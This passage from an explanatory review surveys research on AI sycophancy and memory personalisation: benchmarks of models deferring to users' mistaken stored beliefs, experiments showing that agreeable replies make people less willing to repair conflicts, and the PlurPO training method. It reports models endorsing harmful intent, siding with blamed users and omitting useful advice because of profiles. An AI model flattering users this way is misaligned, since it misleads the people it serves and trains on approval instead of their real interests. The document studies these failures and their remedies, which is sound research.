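Here *i* is what the user might want, *q* is the question and *m* is the set of stored preferences. The last term measures how plausible the wish is for this user. The term before it measures how likely the user would be to phrase the question this way if they had that wish. Someone who wanted fast, rhythmic music would be unlikely to ask for sounds to sleep to, so that wish scores badly even though the user likes such music. In practice, a language model ranks the possible wishes on both terms, and the method chooses the one with the best combined rank.

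The researchers, some of whom work at Huawei, tried the method on failures from a large commercial assistant. The method handled 83% of the preferences correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt. But like the assistance game, it aims only at what the user wants, so it would not check the cook's belief about butter.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests for that. Its tasks check whether an assistant refuses to treat a memory as evidence about facts, applies a preference only in the situations it was meant for, follows good evidence over a remembered opinion, notices when a preference has changed, and still uses memories that apply. In a first experiment, placing a user's mistaken memory before a factual question reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2%. Giving Qwen3-8B, a small model, the whole earlier dialogue reduced its accuracy from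 49.1% to 30.6%. Keeping the full conversation may therefore be less safe than the MIST results suggest, at least for small models.

### Sorting memories by subject

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with every stored note in the model's standing instructions, as in many commercial assistants. It measured cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another, and sycophancy towards stored beliefs. The median model failed on 53% of the leakage cases and about 98% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 4% and 59% respectively.

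These rates do not describe everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. They also counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The benchmark is more useful for comparing remedies, because it includes 100 cases in which the model should use a memory, so a system cannot get a perfect score by forgetting everything.

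One remedy was to pass on only notes that closely resembled the question. This reduced average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed on 97% of the cases where a memory would have helped, up from 20%. Having another language model choose the notes reduced leakage to 31% and raised failures on the helpful cases from 19% to 27%, but hardly changed sycophancy.

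Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the notes and sorted them under headings such as health, finance and employment. Across seven models, a fixed set of eleven headings reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points, from about 56%, but slightly increased failures to use a helpful memory, from 23.3% to 24.4%. Letting the sorting program add its own headings, such as family, worked better, reducing leakage by 8.8 points and those failures to 20.7%. Sorting the notes requires an extra language model call, and a note that belongs under two headings can still end up in the wrong place.

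Sorting barely changed sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. The cook's case shows why, because her mistaken note about butter and her question about her son's hand both belong under health. A well-organised memory therefore puts the mistake where the model will search for information to answer her question.

### The suggestions that disappear

Personal information can also make an answer worse without making it false. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measures this with a framework called PRISK. The researchers collected models' suggestions for 100 requests for advice, worked out which would be useful to each of 50 invented people, and checked how many of those answers included with and without personal information. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful suggestions when given no information about the person and 35.1% when given both a profile and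 retrieved memories. The average drop across 13 models was 41.7 percentage points.

The models left out different things depending on the person's gender, age and physical health, among other factors. If the cook asks for evening class ideas, she might hear about pastry and wine but not Spanish or carpentry. Every suggestion could be sensible, and she would have no way of knowing what was missing.

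Models also used personal details where they did not belong. Their average score for avoiding this fell by 45.9 points on a 100-point scale when they had both a user profile and retrieved memories. The profile caused most of the drop, as it did for sycophancy, and retrieved memories alone caused little. That seems to conflict with OP-Bench, where the memory systems returned notes even for unrelated questions. PRISK first uses a program to check whether a question needs memories, which may explain much of the difference.

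When Claude Haiku 4.5 was made to consider whether it needed the personal information before answering, its score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Its share of useful suggestions rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no information about the person. The model mostly stopped mentioning the personal details, but they still seemed to limit what it suggested.

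## What agreeable assistants do to the people who use them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophantic answers influence users. After a single agreeable reply or conversation, people were more convinced that they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. They also trusted the assistant more.

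### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum whose top comment had blamed the poster, and 6,560 statements about doubtful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The Decoder recounts one example in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

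The endorsement rate is the share of answers that explicitly approve of the user's action, out of all answers that explicitly approve or disapprove:

| Material | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts whose author readers had blamed | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about doubtful acts | – | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is actually a difference in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models' average was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, which means they affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. A 48% increase over the human rate would have been only 58%. On the forum posts the human rate is zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7, although the 47 has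 no human rate to compare it with.

These rates include only answers in which a model took an explicit stance. A typical model did so on 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the doubtful acts, so the rates exclude more than 70% of its answers. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that the models had to answer the forum posts with only a verdict and were tested between March and August 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

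### What one reply or conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four forum dilemmas where readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own past for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

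The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with criticism, in points on scales that run up to 7:

| | Imagined quarrel, 804 people | Imagined quarrel, 801 people | Own quarrel, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
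| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, chatty version influenced people's judgements no more than a machine-like one. The researchers changed the tone but kept the advice the same, so this result is compatible with the finding that training models to sound warm makes them less accurate. In the second experiment, participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than a reply they attributed to AI. Agreement had a larger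 effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so the differences in the table could come from agreement making people more confident, criticism making them less confident, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants had presumably been right, and an assistant that talked them into apologising would not have helped them.

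### What a learning system would conclude

If a company trained an assistant on these participants' ratings, the reward model would learn to score agreeable replies higher, because participants rated them higher for quality. Participants were also more willing to use the agreeable assistant again, which resembles the daily use that companies track. They rated it higher on a trust scale that covered whether it was truthful and genuine, so even a survey about honesty would have favoured the flattering assistant. Participants became less willing to repair the conflict, but companies do not normally measure that in a chat product.

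The high ratings are sincere, but like the thumbs-up for the antibiotics advice, they do not show whether the advice was good for the user. The company could instead ask her a week later whether the advice had helped. That would catch cases where she regretted losing a friend, but if the assistant had convinced her that she was right, she might still be glad she hadn't apologised. Judging by final reward had the same weakness in Bob's case.

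It is less certain that the participants would have considered the outcome worse, because Cheng and colleagues did not report asking them whether they wanted to make up. The audit of preference data also showed that people do not prefer agreement on every subject. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a stronger preference for validation when the user seemed less open to disagreement. The users who most need to hear an objection may therefore be the ones whose ratings most strongly train an assistant to agree.

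### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. In the neutral version, a second step removed any validating language from the assistant's draft reply. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

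Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends and family. An analysis suggested that their satisfaction was lower because the assistant made them feel almost as well understood as other people did.

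The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. Users of the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one did, and the two groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how certain they felt. The assistant started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the study cannot show what happens when it knows its user better.

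In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant did. This result makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of the difference in the live-chat experiment. It doesn't settle the question, because people can become surer of themselves without blaming anyone else more.

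Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is evidence against the idea that users will choose a more honest assistant if a company offers one.

### A warning above the chat

Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring warnings on some chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement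 that this can harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and people's wish to return to it by 0.15 and 0.11. They did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The title slightly overstates the findings. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither effect was statistically significant, but both are close to the significant drop of 0.11 in how objective the assistant seemed. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the confidence intervals for both warnings include reductions of that size. The warnings may therefore help slightly, but they are a weak remedy, and a company has little reason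 to add a warning voluntarily if it makes users less likely to return.

### Intentions, verdicts and kindness

The experiments are good evidence that agreement and criticism affect people's judgements differently, but much weaker evidence about what happens to their relationships. People who say they will apologise do not always do it. The letters are closer to behaviour than the questionnaires, and they changed in the same direction, but Cheng and colleagues did not follow anyone to see whether a friendship recovered. In the three-week study, people became less satisfied with their social lives without any change in the time they spent with others, which is another reason for caution.

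The forum's verdicts are also a doubtful standard. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people about posts where the commenter had blamed the asker, and they agreed with the commenter only 61.9% of the time. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepts that training on user satisfaction can favour agreement, but questions the comparison with people. He notes that people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human standard fits every role an assistant plays. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the quarrel because users often expect AI to be neutral, and their results held when online workers judged the posts instead.

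Isley and colleagues avoid relying on the forum's verdict by comparing each model with itself. They present a quarrel once in the user's voice and once in the third person, and check whether the model blames the user less in the first version. A score of 0.5 means the change of voice makes no difference, and higher scores mean the model favours the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The newer models' scores are encouraging, but a model that told everyone they had done nothing wrong would also score 0.5.

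The remaining doubt is whether measures of sycophancy also count kindness. Someone who has left a cruel partner may need support far more than a balanced review of their own conduct. Even when a person is in the wrong, sympathy can make criticism easier to hear. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite blunt forum comments to acknowledge the asker's perspective but keep the verdict. The rewritten comments scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. Participants also rated them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the asker would be more likely to listen. The preference was at least as strong among participants who thought the asker was wrong.

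This criticism applies mainly to measures that count validation, positivity or indirectness. The endorsement rate counts explicit approval of what the user did, so it should not penalise a sympathetic answer that still tells her she was wrong.

The way a model is made kinder can affect whether it also gives in to the user. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the user. When it answered first and then rewrote the answer more sympathetically without changing the judgement, the score was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern. An assistant could use this two-step method to adapt its tone to each user without changing its verdict to please them.

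### Giving other people a veto

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PlurPO, a training method meant to correct this. PlurPO replaces human ratings with the simulated reactions of the people the advice would affect. It uses two copies of a language model, one that learns and one that stays fixed.

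In one of the paper's examples, a busy researcher asks whether he can let AI write his conference reviews. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The fixed copy lists people whom the decision could affect and keeps the three most relevant. Here they are the authors of the papers, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner.
2. The learning copy writes ten answers. Left to itself it would mostly side with the user, so it writes some answers from the viewpoints of the affected people and others after retelling the request from another person's perspective.
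3. The fixed copy classifies each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays each of the three people, and the researcher himself, and decides whether that person would accept or veto the answer's stance. The authors might veto an answer that tells him to put self-care first, while all four might accept one that asks whether he owes his colleagues a proper reading.
4. The system pairs answers that everyone accepted with answers that at least one person vetoed, and labels the accepted ones as preferred.
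5. The learning copy trains on these pairs, and the whole process repeats twice more with new answers.

The training step minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(a)-g(v)]\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|a|}\log\pi(a\mid x),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the request, *a* is the accepted answer and *v* is the vetoed one. For any answer *y*, *g*(*y*) measures how much more likely the model in training, *π*, is to give *y* than the starting version, *π*ref. The function *σ* is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its starting version. The first term is direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the vetoed one. The second term rewards the model for making the accepted answer likely in absolute terms. Its weight is *α*, and |*a*| is the length of the accepted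 answer.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of the user, whereas PlurPO gives one to the user and one to each of the selected people around him. PlurPO does not add up their preferences, so if three people mildly dislike an answer and one finds it acceptable, the answer is ruled out only if one of the three would veto it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report these results:

| Sycophantic error | Before | After |
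|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a statement of harmful intent | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Siding with a poster whom the forum blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clearing both people when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from people's endorsement rate on requests for advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The rates for harmful intent and advice again count only answers with an explicit stance. This matters a great deal, as the counts for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, show. They come from about 1,000 answers of each kind:

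| | Explicitly endorse the user | Explicitly criticise the user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, before | 80 | 73 |
| Harmful intent, after | 24 | 831 |
| Advice, before | 95 | 20 |
| Advice, after | 137 | 145 |
| Advice, answers by people | 190 | 193 |

The model mostly learned to object where it had previously avoided taking a stance, which is a clear improvement when someone announces a plan to hurt another person. On requests for advice, it explicitly endorsed more users than before. Its endorsement rate fell only because it also criticised seven times as many users as before. Both changes brought it closer to the answers that people gave.

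A model that objects more often will sometimes object to people who did nothing wrong. On the forum posts, PlurPO blamed more of the posters whom readers had cleared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plot this error rate but don't give the number in their text. They report, however, that the model's verdicts were better overall, counting both kinds of mistake. When the model judged the same quarrel from both sides, it blamed both people about as often as it cleared both, which suggests it gave them the same verdict in roughly half the quarrels. Some of those verdicts may be fair, since both people can be at fault.

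In the first round of training on advice, at least one of the simulated people vetoed 84% of the answers that challenged the user and 85% of those that endorsed him, so they were not simply rejecting agreement. But the settings largely determine how critical the model becomes. In preliminary tests, it endorsed users in 80% of its explicit answers with *α* at 0, 57% with *α* at 0.5 and 33% with *α* at 0.8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose 0.5, which came close to the human rate of 53%. In a separate test, the endorsement rate fell with every round of training, from 83% to 70% to 45%. The method can create its training pairs without human labels, but the researchers still used people's answers to decide how much criticism was enough.

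Simulating the affected people seems to matter. When Qwen3-8B chose between answers without simulating anyone, training increased its endorsement of harmful intent from 52% to 59%. Telling the untrained model to consider the people affected reduced the rate to 13%, compared with 2.8% for PlurPO. The simulation also had a side effect. After training on statements of harmful intent, the model replied as if it were a character in the user's story 27% of the time, sometimes describing its own hurt feelings. An extra round of training reduced this to 5%.

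PlurPO also depends on how well a model simulates other people. With the settings chosen for Qwen3-8B, the people simulated by Llama 3.1 8B vetoed every answer, which left nothing to learn from until the researchers adjusted the procedure. A model could also give the affected people stereotyped opinions, and its only information about them comes from the user. If a user leaves out that his friend had already forgiven him, the simulated friend may veto an answer that the real one would welcome.

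Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test the trained models on users, so it is unknown whether the models' answers make anyone more willing to repair a conflict. Users may also like the models less. The vetoes apply to an answer's stance but not its tone, so a harsh answer can pass as easily as a kind one. Developers could have the trained model reach its verdict first and then rewrite the answer sympathetically, as Isley and colleagues did, and test whether people listen.
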